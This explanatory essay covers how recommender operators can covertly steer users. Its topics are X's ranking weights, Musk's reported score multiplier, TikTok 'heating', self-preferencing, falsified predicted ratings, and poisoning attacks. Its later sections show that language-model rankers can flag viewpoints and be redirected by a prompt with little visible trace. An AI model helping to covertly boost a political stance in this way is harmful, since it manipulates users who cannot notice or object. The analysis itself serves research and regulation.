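# Manipulation of User Preferences by Recommender Operators, and Safeguards Against It

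## How a recommender works and what counts as manipulation by its operator

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts on a social network, the next video, or the products on a shop's front page. It usually does this without a query from the user. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, point out that the technology took off in the 1990s and that online commerce has driven most of its uses since. A recommender's operator is the company or person who controls its objective, rules and data. A recommender need not make a profit, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that it must always be useful to its operator by some measure.

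That measure can diverge from the user's interest. An operator who decides what millions of people see each day could use that position to change what they want, believe or buy, and most of them would have no way of noticing. How the operator could do this depends on how the recommender works. Whether it counts as manipulation is a separate question, which philosophers have not settled even for one person influencing another.

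### One request for a feed

Most operators keep the workings of their recommenders secret, but the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. The notes to its May release describe the path of a request (X, 2026). In August, X added its filters and the weights that decide the order of posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly this code, but it is detailed enough to follow a request from start to finish.

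When a user opens the app, the system loads a record of the posts they have recently liked, replied to and shared, and the accounts they follow. It then fetches a candidate set, the pool of posts that might appear. Some candidates are recent posts from followed accounts, and the rest come from a search across the whole network. The search represents the user as a list of numbers *u* and each post as a list of numbers *v* (called embeddings), and fetches the posts for which the product *u* · *v* is largest. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted analysis of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

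The operator can already intervene at this stage, in a way that is very hard to notice. Later stages only rank the posts that were fetched, so a post left out of the candidate set never receives a low score that someone might later find and question.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Much of this filtering follows the user's own instructions, but the operator chooses the filters and can add more.

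Then a model predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted from the Grok-1 model of its sister company xAI. For each post, it estimates the probability of actions such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking on the author's profile, blocking and reporting. The August code contains about sixty such predictions. The operator influences this stage by choosing the training data and which actions to predict, and this influence is hard to see from outside. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that biases visible in earlier versions of the code are now hidden in the trained model, because it has learned to treat posts that provoke many reactions as interesting. Such training would plausibly have this effect, but the claim is not based on a measurement of X's model.

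The predictions then collapse into a single number, the ranking score:

*s* = Σ *w*ₐ · P(action *a*)

The recommender multiplies each predicted probability P by a weight *w* and adds up the products. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.02% of a report, so its score is 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0468, or about 0.123. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the operator cuts the reply weight from 5 to 1, A's score falls to about 0.037 and B's to about 0.003, so A ranks higher even though nothing about the user or the posts has changed.

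These weights apply to the estimated chance that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not to counts of past reports or likes. A claim that circulated after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore wrong. The weights also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, written about an earlier release, warned that platforms often adjust them. If an X user named Mick read the newer code correctly in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for a like was 0.708 by December 2026.

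After computing the weighted sum, X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, lowers the scores of second and later posts by the same author, and raises the score of an occasional post by a little-known account. An operator can add to or multiply any score for its own reasons, which is called a boost if it raises the score and a demotion if it lowers it. The system keeps the top 50 posts and runs a visibility check that can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. The check applies 26 more rules to strangers' posts than to posts from accounts the user follows, so a post shown to one user may be dropped for another. About 35 posts remain. Finally, the system places the adverts, and it may reorder ordinary posts so that adverts appear only beside content that X classes as safe for brands.

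Most of these interventions have mundane, defensible purposes. But manipulation is hard to spot in the code, because a rule against spam and a rule against a political opponent can both be written as a label with a multiplier attached.

### Ranking by behaviour and ranking by content

The predictions rest on two basic kinds of evidence. Behaviour-based ranking uses records of who clicked, liked or watched what. Its classic form is collaborative filtering, which Stray and colleagues sum up as "people who liked this also liked that". Suppose Ana and Ben have watched the same three cooking videos, and Ben then watches a film about beekeeping. The system offers Ana the film, and it can do so without any information about the film's subject or even that it is a film.

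Content-based curation selects or ranks items by what they say or show. For example, a system uses a classifier, an embedding or a language model to determine from a new video's transcript that it is about beekeeping. Ana has watched two other beekeeping videos, so the system recommends this one to her, perhaps within a minute of its upload and before anyone else has seen it.

Real systems use both user behaviour and post content, so a feed can rank posts by behaviour while filtering them by content. X's ranking model, for example, works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and the company says it has removed every hand-made feature for judging relevance. The same release includes a separate service that reads posts to detect spam, sort them into categories and enforce policy.

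### Operators and outsiders

A good deal of computer science research covers "manipulating recommender systems", but nearly all of it studies manipulation by outsiders rather than by the operator. In a poisoning attack, an outsider feeds the system fake profiles, ratings or reviews so that it promotes the attacker's product, demotes a rival's, or performs worse in general. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 48 papers on such attacks and 46 on defences. It describes the attack as two nested optimisation problems. The operator trains its model to minimise the error of its recommendations on all the data it holds, both real and fake. The attacker anticipates this and chooses the fake data that will best serve the attacker's goal after training.

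Research on poisoning attacks assumes that the operator is an honest victim, so little of it applies when the operator is the manipulator. An attacker has to guess at a hidden model, pay for every fake account and get past the operator's detectors, whereas an operator who wants a product at the top of the list can change a weight in the model. The operator also controls the defences (filtering out suspicious profiles and training models that tolerate bad data), so they don't protect users from the operator. Poisoning studies usually measure how far recommendation accuracy fell or how far a target item moved in the ranking, whereas the main question about manipulation by an operator is whether anybody came to want the item.

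### Preference, belief and behaviour

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something, including habits and gut reactions. A belief is about how the world is rather than how it ought to be. Behaviour is what a person observably does, such as clicking, watching, buying or voting.

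Beliefs, preferences and behaviour can change separately. Someone whose feed shows her months of posts about burglaries may come to think that burglary is rising, which is a change of belief. She may come to want longer prison sentences, or to care more about crime than about schools, which are changes of preference. Or she may buy a better lock without changing her beliefs or preferences. Behaviour can also change preferences. Franklin and colleagues stress that people often do something first and come to like it afterwards, so a system designed only to get clicks can end up changing tastes.

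Experiments mostly measure behaviour, because operators already log it. Academic studies often add questionnaires about beliefs and stated preferences. Nobody observes a preference directly. Economists infer "revealed preferences" from choices, but a choice is ambiguous evidence. A man who watches short clips until two in the morning may love them, or he may be failing to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that separating what a person wants from how rationally he pursues it requires assumptions about what counts as rational, in addition to observations of his behaviour. People also misreport their preferences when asked, and the wording of a question sways their answers. Recommender companies have largely given up on ratings because past behaviour better predicts what users do next.

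A change in click logs also doesn't prove that preferences have changed, because users can only click on what they are shown. If an operator removes all posts about climate change from the candidate set, clicks on those posts drop to zero, though users may be as interested in the climate as before. To show a preference shift, an experimenter would have to give these users and a control group the same free choice of posts afterwards and see whether the two groups choose differently.

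### Four marks of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four factors on which existing definitions of manipulation depend: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not try to settle the philosophers' dispute over those definitions. The paper focuses on systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it, and leaves deliberate use by operators to other work. The four factors also apply to operators, with some adjustment.

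A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. An operator has one if influencing people brings it revenue, votes or political favour. An incentive alone is weak evidence of influence, since a system may never learn to act on it.

Intent is an awkward term to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues apply it to systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this. For an operator, intent has its ordinary meaning, and evidence such as an internal email can establish it.

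*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not agree. Whether a recommender counts as covert depends on what its users are expected to know. Most users know that some algorithm picks their posts, but few know the weights, and fewer know how the model was trained. Under a strict enough definition, every commercial feed is covert, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single threshold fits all contexts.

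Under one recent definition, an action *harms* a person if they would, on balance, have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action, and deciding what "better off" means.

A clearly labelled advert is mostly persuasion rather than manipulation. The advertiser has an incentive and intends to influence the user, but she can see from the label that somebody is paying to do so. However, the label doesn't show how the advert was targeted. If the operator chose to show it to her at this hour because she tends to spend when tired, the part of the influence that makes it effective is hidden from her.

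An operator might secretly multiply the scores of posts that favour one political party. This involves incentive, intent and covertness, but harm is harder to show. Some users would have backed that party anyway, others may later be glad they came to support it, and the boost may have moved nobody. A definition that requires proof of harm would not count this as manipulation, which seems wrong. The better explanation of what is wrong with the boost is that users had no chance to object.

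In the third case, a feed trained to maximise time spent turns some of its users into addicts, though nobody at the company planned it. The harm is plain, the incentive was built into the training, and users do not see what is happening to them. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in deciding, so this case falls outside their definition. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it. I find Baron's version hard to reject once the operator has seen the usage figures and left the system running, because the effect is then no longer an accident.

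The most useful criteria for judging operators are whether the influence is covert and whose ends it serves. On this reading, manipulation is covert influence on a user that serves the influencer's ends. The secret boost and the addictive feed both count, without anyone having to show that the boost did harm or that the feed's operator intended to manipulate. But this narrower definition excludes making organ donation the default on a form, which raises registrations because people rarely bother to change a default. Some philosophers call that manipulation even though it benefits others.

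### Why a change of preference is not enough

A significant change in a user's preferences is not enough to establish manipulation. Carroll and colleagues discuss work that counts any such change as manipulation, a definition that would let one measure manipulation by comparing preferences before and after, but they reject it. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good. An informative news recommender will probably change some of its readers' views. Software that orders mathematics exercises is meant to change its students, and a user might ask a recommender to make her keener on mathematics, which would be clear consent to influence.

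The definition also misses cases in which a user's preferences are the same before and after. An operator can steer a purchase by hiding a cheaper product without weakening the buyer's wish for a low price. An operator could also keep a preference from changing by withholding posts that would have led the user to reconsider.

A more careful version compares how users changed with how they would have changed on their own. Carroll and other researchers have tried to estimate these "natural shifts". This deals with the case of the news reader, but it assumes that the natural shift is the right one, even though some people would grow more polarised on their own. It also requires choosing what to compare the recommender with, which could be posts in random order, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The same operator could look manipulative compared with one of these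 and harmless compared with another.

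## Steering by hand: weights, boosts and false scores

An operator that wants users to see more of something can edit the ranking weights by hand, multiply the scores of chosen posts, push an item into the feed regardless of its score, or display a false number beside it. Operators can decide to do any of this without a model that learns to influence people, and several such decisions have become public.

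### One pair of posts

Suppose a feed predicts only likes and replies, and gives them weights of 1 and 10. (X's August code used the same ratio.) Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The user sees A first. The operator can reverse the order in several ways.

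| Setting | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 and 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| Reply weight halved to 5 | 0.20 | 0.225 | B |
| Original weights, B multiplied by 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.325 | B |
| Original weights, A multiplied by 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.25 | B |

The last three rows look the same to the user but affect everyone else very differently. Halving the reply weight changes the score of every post on the network that anyone might reply to. An operator who did this to promote B would also promote many posts it had no interest in, and might bury some that it liked. The boost affects only B, and any factor above 1.2 would have been enough.

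Changing the weights is easier to defend, though, because every feed needs weights and no set of weights is neutral. In this example, the order flips once the reply weight falls below about 6.7, but there is no principled reason to call a weight of 7 honest and a weight of 6 dishonest.

Shops have the same problem with prices. Jens-Uwe Franck and Martin Peitz, a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, set out a simple scoring rule for a marketplace in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (October 2026):

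*s* = *v* − α*p*

Here *v* is the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to this user, *p* is the price, and α sets how much the price counts. For example, one pair of headphones might be worth €100 to the user and cost €80, while another is worth €90 and costs €60. With α = 1, the rule ranks by what the buyer gains, so the cheaper pair ranks first with a score of 30 against 20. With α = 0, the rule ignores price, and the more expensive pair ranks first with 100 against 90. The more expensive pair ranks first whenever α is below 0.5.

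Franck and Peitz also relate α to the weights a shop gives buyers' gains and sellers' profits. If those weights are λ and 1 − λ, and all the sellers have the same costs, then α = 2 − 1/λ. Ignoring price (α = 0) therefore means weighting buyers and sellers equally, though a shop could make it sound like a service to the customer by describing it as ranking purely by relevance.

### The owner's posts on Twitter

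On 12 February 2023, Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Musk had bought Twitter the previous October. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million impressions, while Musk's drew about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Two days later, Platformer reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* that Musk flew back to California the night of the game, that his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix his engagement, and that roughly 80 people worked on the problem.

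By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, the engineers had deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The code also let his posts skip the quality filters and exempted him from the rules that stop one account flooding the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. In the worked example, a factor of 1,000 would give a post with a 0.1% chance of a like, and no chance of a reply, a score of 1, more than three times post A's score. Platformer's sources said the company later lowered the factor but kept the boost.

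Platformer based its report on documents and interviews with unnamed people. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called it "bogus" and said he was going after a "disgruntled employee" whom he blamed for it. In a statement on 17 February, partly reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he cited his likes and views over six months and admitted only to a brief bug. A boost lasting a few days would barely change a six-month average. Musk did not dispute at the time that his posts had swamped the feed, and he posted a joke about it on the Tuesday. Whether this was deliberate remains in dispute, but the documents and the detail favour Platformer's account.

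*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) covers the same fortnight, using data that another team collected from the feeds of 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. The data included each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds, captured at the same time. Because the sample leaned heavily to the left, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 left-leaning ones of similar background. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The next largest gain for any account was 39 people, and the president's official account fell from 74 to 68.

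This confirms that the algorithm greatly widened Musk's audience, but not that a special multiplier caused this. A system that ranks by predicted engagement would promote a famous and provocative account without any instruction, and the counts combine days before and after the reported change. The code Twitter published on 31 March included a flag for posts written by Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think the flag was probably for testing, so it shows little more than that engineers tracked his posts separately.

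In the algorithmic feed, accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying the company reached an average of 1.5 more of the 376 users than comparable accounts did. This was the strongest positive association in the analysis, which controlled for follower numbers, political leaning and posting style. Musk may have replied to accounts that were already rising. But if the association is causal, an owner with a boosted account can pass on some of that boost by replying to people, without keeping a list of favoured accounts that could be leaked.

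The same analysis suggests how weights could favour one political side even if none is tied to political affiliation. Accounts that posted more conflict-stirring material gained reach, and right-leaning accounts posted more of it on average (30% of their posts, against 22% for left-leaning ones). The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for this difference, verification and Musk's attention.

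In October 2024, Fortune (2024) tested Musk's visibility with twelve new accounts that neither followed him nor engaged with his posts. His posts appeared on all twelve within two sessions, and in about 90% of sessions overall. These results could reflect a continuing boost or a system that shows new users whatever is most popular, and Fortune published no comparison with a similarly famous account.

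### Demotion

Soon after buying Twitter, Musk announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", which in practice means demotion. Demotion is harder to notice than boosting, which puts an account where people see it. A demoted account gets fewer views, and its owner can't tell whether it was penalized or people lost interest.

Twitter's staff had this difficulty when they looked into Musk's falling numbers. Some suspected that too many people had blocked or muted him. Others suspected a technical fault, since by some internal estimates his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. The week before, Musk had fired an engineer who had suggested that the public was losing interest. The staff worked through the night on the problem even though they had the code and the logs, and an ordinary user who suspects a demotion has much less information.

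Even when there is good evidence that an operator demotes certain content, its motive may be unclear. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts lost reach in the algorithmic feed if they posted more external links, and suggested that an algorithm built to keep people on the site might produce this result. An operator might also penalise links to reduce spam or to weaken a rival site. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list fifteen objectives that can pull a recommender away from independent advice, including selling the operator's own offers and ideological influence. They warn of a gap between the design choices that outsiders can observe and the objectives behind them.

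### Inserted items

An operator can also decide in advance how many people will see an item. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed on 20 January 2023 that TikTok staff did this by hand, which they called heating. According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, an employee enters a number of views and the system makes sure that the video reaches it. A multiplier doesn't guarantee a number of views, because a boosted post is still ranked against the other posts in each user's candidate set.

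Forbes's sources were six current and former employees and an internal document, the "MINT Heating Playbook". Heated videos made up around 1–2% of all daily video views, according to PetaPixel's *TikTok Admits Its Own Employees Can Decide What Videos Go Viral* (2023). TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reported that employees described heating as a way to attract influencers and brands by inflating their view counts. It added that Google and Facebook had also promoted chosen content, but had disclosed it.

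TikTok did not deny the practice. A spokesperson said that only a few people in the United States could approve such promotion there, and that it covered about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, according to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023). This is compatible with the playbook's figure, which is a share of views rather than of videos. If both figures described the same market, the average heated video would have had 500 to 1,000 times its proportional share of views, roughly as expected of a tool for making videos go viral.

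The evidence that heating took place is therefore strong, but these reports contain no evidence that anyone used it to change political opinions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US Justice Department nonetheless cited heating in a July 2024 court filing to argue that manipulation of TikTok's algorithm was "not an abstract" threat. The filing was right about the capability, because a system that can deliver a million views to a singer can also deliver them to propaganda.

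An inserted item can also influence people who do not choose it. Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig tested this with investments, in a paper for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). In an online study with 535 valid sessions, they asked participants, mostly in their twenties, how they would invest €5,000. A control group chose among public bonds, gold and mixed funds, with return and risk both rising in that order. A second group could also choose shares, which offered a higher return at much greater risk.

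Adding a riskier fourth option led significantly more people to choose the mixed funds, which had been the riskiest option and now looked like a compromise. Normally, a new option would take some choices away from each of the others. Adding a very safe savings book seemed to help bonds in the same way, but that result was not statistically significant. The money was imaginary, so the size of the effect in a real bank is uncertain. Still, a shop that wanted to sell mixed funds could use this method without making false statements about any product.

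### Operators that favour their own offers

Boosts for an operator's own products, which economists call self-preferencing, are the best documented in official sources. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranks services of its parent company Alphabet, including comparison shopping, flights and trains, more favourably than the Digital Markets Act allows. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, for a breach that had lasted 28 months. A search engine responds to queries, so it is not quite a recommender in the sense used here, but its ranking works in a similar way.

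The Commission had already fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that it had ended the practice, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. *Self-preferencing and foreclosure in digital markets* (Motta, 2022) discusses comparable cases against Amazon, Apple and Facebook. Such cases offer firmer evidence than a leak, because the Commission can demand internal documents and the company can respond before the decision. They establish favourable treatment, but not whether buyers ended up with something they wanted less.

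Franck and Peitz address that question with theories of harm, competition lawyers' term for hypotheses about how a practice hurts competition and consumers. Their October paper has two main branches.

*Foreclosure* means shutting out competitors. A platform can steer buyers away from the sellers whose competition keeps a favoured offer's price down. For example, a shop might rank its own batteries above a cheaper rival brand until the rival gives up, which would let the shop charge more. A platform can also protect its position as the gateway to customers, for example by lowering the rank of a hotel that offers cheaper rooms on the hotel's own website. The platform need not own any hotels to do this, and the guest may never learn that a lower price existed.

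*Exploitation* means extracting more from the people who already depend on the platform. The platform can steer users to offers that earn it a higher return, make unpaid results worse so that sellers have to pay for prominence, or use what it knows about users to take more of their money. This branch is closer to manipulation as the previous section defined it, because the influence serves the operator and works best on users who do not know about it.

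Franck and Peitz argue that self-preferencing is neither necessary nor sufficient for these harms. A platform may rank its own product first because that product is the best match, and it can do as much damage by favouring an outside seller who pays a higher commission. They also reject using an unfiltered list as the baseline, because users come to the platform to have offers selected and ordered for them.

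The remaining difficulty is that sellers adapt. Suppose the headphone shop sets α above 1, so that price counts for more than the buyer's own gain would justify. If prices stay the same, some buyers get a cheap pair that suits them worse, which is a welfare loss. But sellers who want to rank well now have a reason to cut prices, and buyers may come out ahead. Franck and Peitz warn that the estimated effect on welfare can even change sign depending on whether prices are held fixed or allowed to adjust. The effect of a boost on sales is therefore not enough to establish whether it hurt anyone.

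The stakes are large in any case. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites a 2013 McKinsey estimate that recommendations generated 35% of Amazon's sales. That figure is old and presumably includes purchases people would have made anyway.

### False predicted ratings

The methods so far change which items people see. An operator can also leave the selection alone and lie about how much the user will like an item. Many systems have displayed a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this 4.5 stars", which the user has no way to check.

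Gediminas Adomavicius and co-workers have run randomised experiments on such numbers for years, and *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the results. In the basic design, participants see a predicted rating that the researchers have secretly raised or lowered, then watch or listen to the item and rate it themselves. Moving the prediction by one star moved participants' ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television programmes, songs and jokes, whether the researchers invented the predicted rating or altered one from a real system.

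The effect also appeared when people rated a programme they had just watched, so poor memory can't be the whole explanation. Memory may still play a part, since someone who can't quite recall a film from last year might lean on the number on the screen.

A participant might still adjust a rating to be agreeable, since no money is at stake. A second set of experiments let participants buy digital songs at a price they named, between 0 and 99 cents. Each extra star in the displayed prediction raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, or nearly 10 cents for a song they valued at 50 cents. The effect persisted when participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

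The researchers tried seven display designs. Graphical ones produced slightly less bias than numbers, but none removed it. Average ratings from other users, which are far more common online than personal predictions, biased users about as much. The two effects were not additive when both were shown.

However, a list of top recommendations with no ratings beside the items produced no discernible bias in people's later ratings, so the bias came from the displayed number rather than the recommendation itself. This limits what the experiments imply for social feeds, which typically don't show users a prediction of how much they will enjoy a post. The 0.35 stars is therefore not an estimate of how much a boost in such a feed changes opinions.

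It is also unclear whether the participants' preferences changed. Paying more for a song is better evidence of a change than a questionnaire answer, but a person who trusts the system may reasonably pay more because they take its prediction as information about quality. A change in preference would have to last after the false score was gone, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has looked at whether the effect lasts even a day.

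The distorted ratings also go back into the system as training data. Suppose a user would have given a film 3 stars, but the operator displays a prediction of 4. If she shifts by the average amount, she rates it 3.35. The logged error is then 0.65 stars instead of 1, so the false prediction looks more accurate than it was, and a model trained on her rating will somewhat overestimate how much she likes such films. An operator that inflated scores to promote a film could therefore unintentionally hide some of the evidence that would otherwise appear in its accuracy figures.

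### What it costs the operator

Most of these methods are limited in practice because somebody has to name the accounts or items to target. Operators have to specify an identifier for a boost, an employee has to pick the video to heat, and a false rating has to be assigned to a particular film. Changing the weights is the only method that doesn't require naming targets, but it is less precise.

Steering by hand leaves evidence. The multiplier for Musk's posts involved about 80 people, many of them afraid for their jobs, and a detailed account was public within two days. TikTok had written a manual for heating, and six people talked about it. Twitter's flag for Musk's posts was still in the code when the company published it the following month. Each of these exposures depended on an insider or on the release of code that the operator could have edited first. A single engineer who multiplies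 one account's scores by 1.2 leaves much less evidence, so the known cases probably over-represent clumsy operators and large teams.

Boosting also makes the feed worse, because each boosted item takes a place that the model would have filled with something the user was more likely to respond to. Users who opened Twitter that Monday complained at once. Google's fine of 0.13% of turnover suggests that the legal penalty can be slight by comparison.

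Naming what to boost also limits the operator to things that already exist. The operator can list a politician's account, but not the posts in which thousands of strangers will express an opinion tomorrow in their own words. To boost those posts by hand, employees would have to read posts as they arrived, and a large network has far too many for that. Software that classifies posts by meaning could identify them instead.

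## Does ranking by content make manipulation easier?

The main reason to think that content-based curation makes manipulation easier is that the operator no longer has to name what it wants to promote. The argument has four premises:

- A content model can label every new item as soon as someone uploads it.
- It recognises an item's viewpoint and tone as well as its topic.
- It takes orders in plain language, so an operator can change what a feed favours by rewriting a sentence.
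- The order can hide a political preference behind a word such as "quality".

If all four claims are true, an operator can promote a viewpoint instead of a person. The evidence for the first three is good. One study gives the fourth some support, and how far an operator could exploit it depends on who runs the model and who can see its instructions.

### Finding posts that nobody has listed

Suppose that people on a social network write 1,000 posts about a referendum in one hour, and the operator wants to promote the 100 that support a Yes vote. Working by hand, it can boost a list of accounts that it knows favour Yes. If those accounts wrote 30 of the 100 posts, the operator misses the other 70, which come from people who seldom discuss politics or who joined last week.

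A classifier can read all 1,000 posts instead. Its recall is the share of the Yes posts that it flags, and its precision is the share of the posts it flags that support Yes. With a recall of 88% and a precision of 62%, it flags 88 of the 100 Yes posts. It flags about 142 posts in total (88 / 0.62), so about 54 of them are flagged wrongly.

Real classifiers perform at about this level on a related task. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the videos that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled conspiratorial or extreme with human labels for 300 videos. The model's recall was 88% and its precision 62%. Claude Sonnet 5 had lower recall (57%) but higher precision (73%). With Claude Sonnet 5's figures, a classifier in the referendum example would catch 57 Yes posts, nearly twice as many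 as the list finds, and wrongly flag about 21 other posts.

The mistakes matter less to the operator than one might expect. Suppose every post would normally get the same number of views, and a boosted post gets twice as many as an unboosted one. Boosting the list raises the Yes posts' share of all views from 10% to 12.6%. Boosting everything the 88% classifier flags raises it to 16.5%, even with the mistakes. The mistakes also make the manipulation somewhat harder to detect, because anyone who inspected the boosted posts would find that more than a third did not support Yes.

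Precision also depends on how common the stance is. The classifier in the example wrongly flags 54 of the 900 other posts, or 6%. If that rate and the recall stay the same while the stance becomes rarer or more common, precision changes a great deal:

| Posts in 1,000 that take the stance | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59 | 13% |
| 100 | 88 | 54 | 62% |
| 500 | 440 | 30 | 94% |

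Even in the top row, a boost would raise the rare opinion's share of views from 1% to nearly 1.8%. A demotion would be clumsier because it would penalise 59 bystanders to reach nine targets, and some of the bystanders would complain. Precision measured in a test is therefore unlikely to match precision on a live feed unless the stance is about as common in both.

The classifier is also faster, because a behaviour-based system has to wait for people to react. On a network where posts get most of their views within hours, that head start covers much of the time when people are seeing a post.

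### Viewpoint as well as topic

Two posts about immigration can share most of their vocabulary but take opposite sides, so an operator with a political aim needs a model that can distinguish between them.

Current models can rate the political leaning of content accurately, at least for American politics. Ghasemian and colleagues' study used a prompt to score every video from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human annotators. "Problematic" content was much harder to label. Two research assistants who labelled the 300 videos agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When careful people disagree about a label, an operator can change what it covers without making any single decision that looks plainly wrong.

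Ghasemian and colleagues also tested whether language models would use political cues without being told to. They built artificial viewing histories that covered one topic from one side, then asked the models to rank videos on that topic from across the political spectrum. The prompt asked only for a good match with the user's history. They scored each ranking by the chance that a video of one kind ranked above a video of another, so 0.5 would mean no preference between them. After a strongly right-wing history, strongly right-wing videos scored 0.80–0.89 on immigration, 0.76–0.84 on elections and 0.52–0.78 on abortion, while strongly left-wing videos scored below 0.5 in every case. Left-wing histories produced the opposite pattern.

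In a second test, the models had to choose between videos on the same topic from the opposite side and videos on another topic from the same side. On abortion and immigration, the models put topic first, even though this meant showing a conservative viewer liberal videos. On elections they leaned towards the viewer's side, most clearly with Qwen3.8, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that "elections" is a weak topic to match on because election videos also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration. An operator who checked the ranker only on abortion would have concluded that it ignored partisanship.

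A simple comparison of embeddings stayed on topic in all three cases. With the topic held constant, it also favoured the viewer's side, but less strongly at the extremes. The ability to detect viewpoint therefore predates language models, though they seem to make more use of it.

### One feed under two prompts

The main experiment in the same study bears on how easily an operator can redirect a ranker. It started from records of Americans' YouTube browsing in 2021 and 2022, collected by Nielsen, a media measurement company. Because the records didn't include YouTube's recommendations, researchers in earlier work had replayed the viewing histories with automated accounts and saved up to 30 sidebar recommendations after each video.

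Ghasemian and colleagues split these histories into overlapping sessions of ten videos and kept the ones with plenty of political or social content. This left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Left-leaning sessions were scarce, so the main results cover the 5,965 sessions that leaned right or strongly right.

Three language models then reordered the sidebar: GPT-4o-mini, the newer and more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8. Each model used short summaries of the ten watched videos and the 30 candidates. One prompt contained only an instruction to match the user's recent viewing. The other added instructions to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints and to move conspiratorial or extreme political videos down. The users, videos and models were the same under both prompts.

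The table gives the chance that a problematic video ranked above one that was not. In YouTube's own order the figure was 0.48.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user's viewing | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match, broaden and demote | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The difference was large at the top of the list, where most people look. Problematic videos made up 20% of the top five in YouTube's order, with higher places weighted more heavily. That share rose to 35% with the matching prompt on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8, and fell to between 10% and 15% with the longer prompt. The longer prompt also undid much or all of the tilt towards the user's own political side.

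The instruction erased most of the matching prompt's gains in similarity to what the user had been watching and went on to watch. The rankings were still at least as relevant as YouTube's order by the study's measures. A user who saw only the second ranking would have found suitable videos in the sidebar and no sign that an instruction had pushed one class of video down.

This is strong evidence that an operator can redirect a ranker with a few sentences. However, the study used a benign instruction, and no user saw the new rankings, so it did not measure their effect on users.

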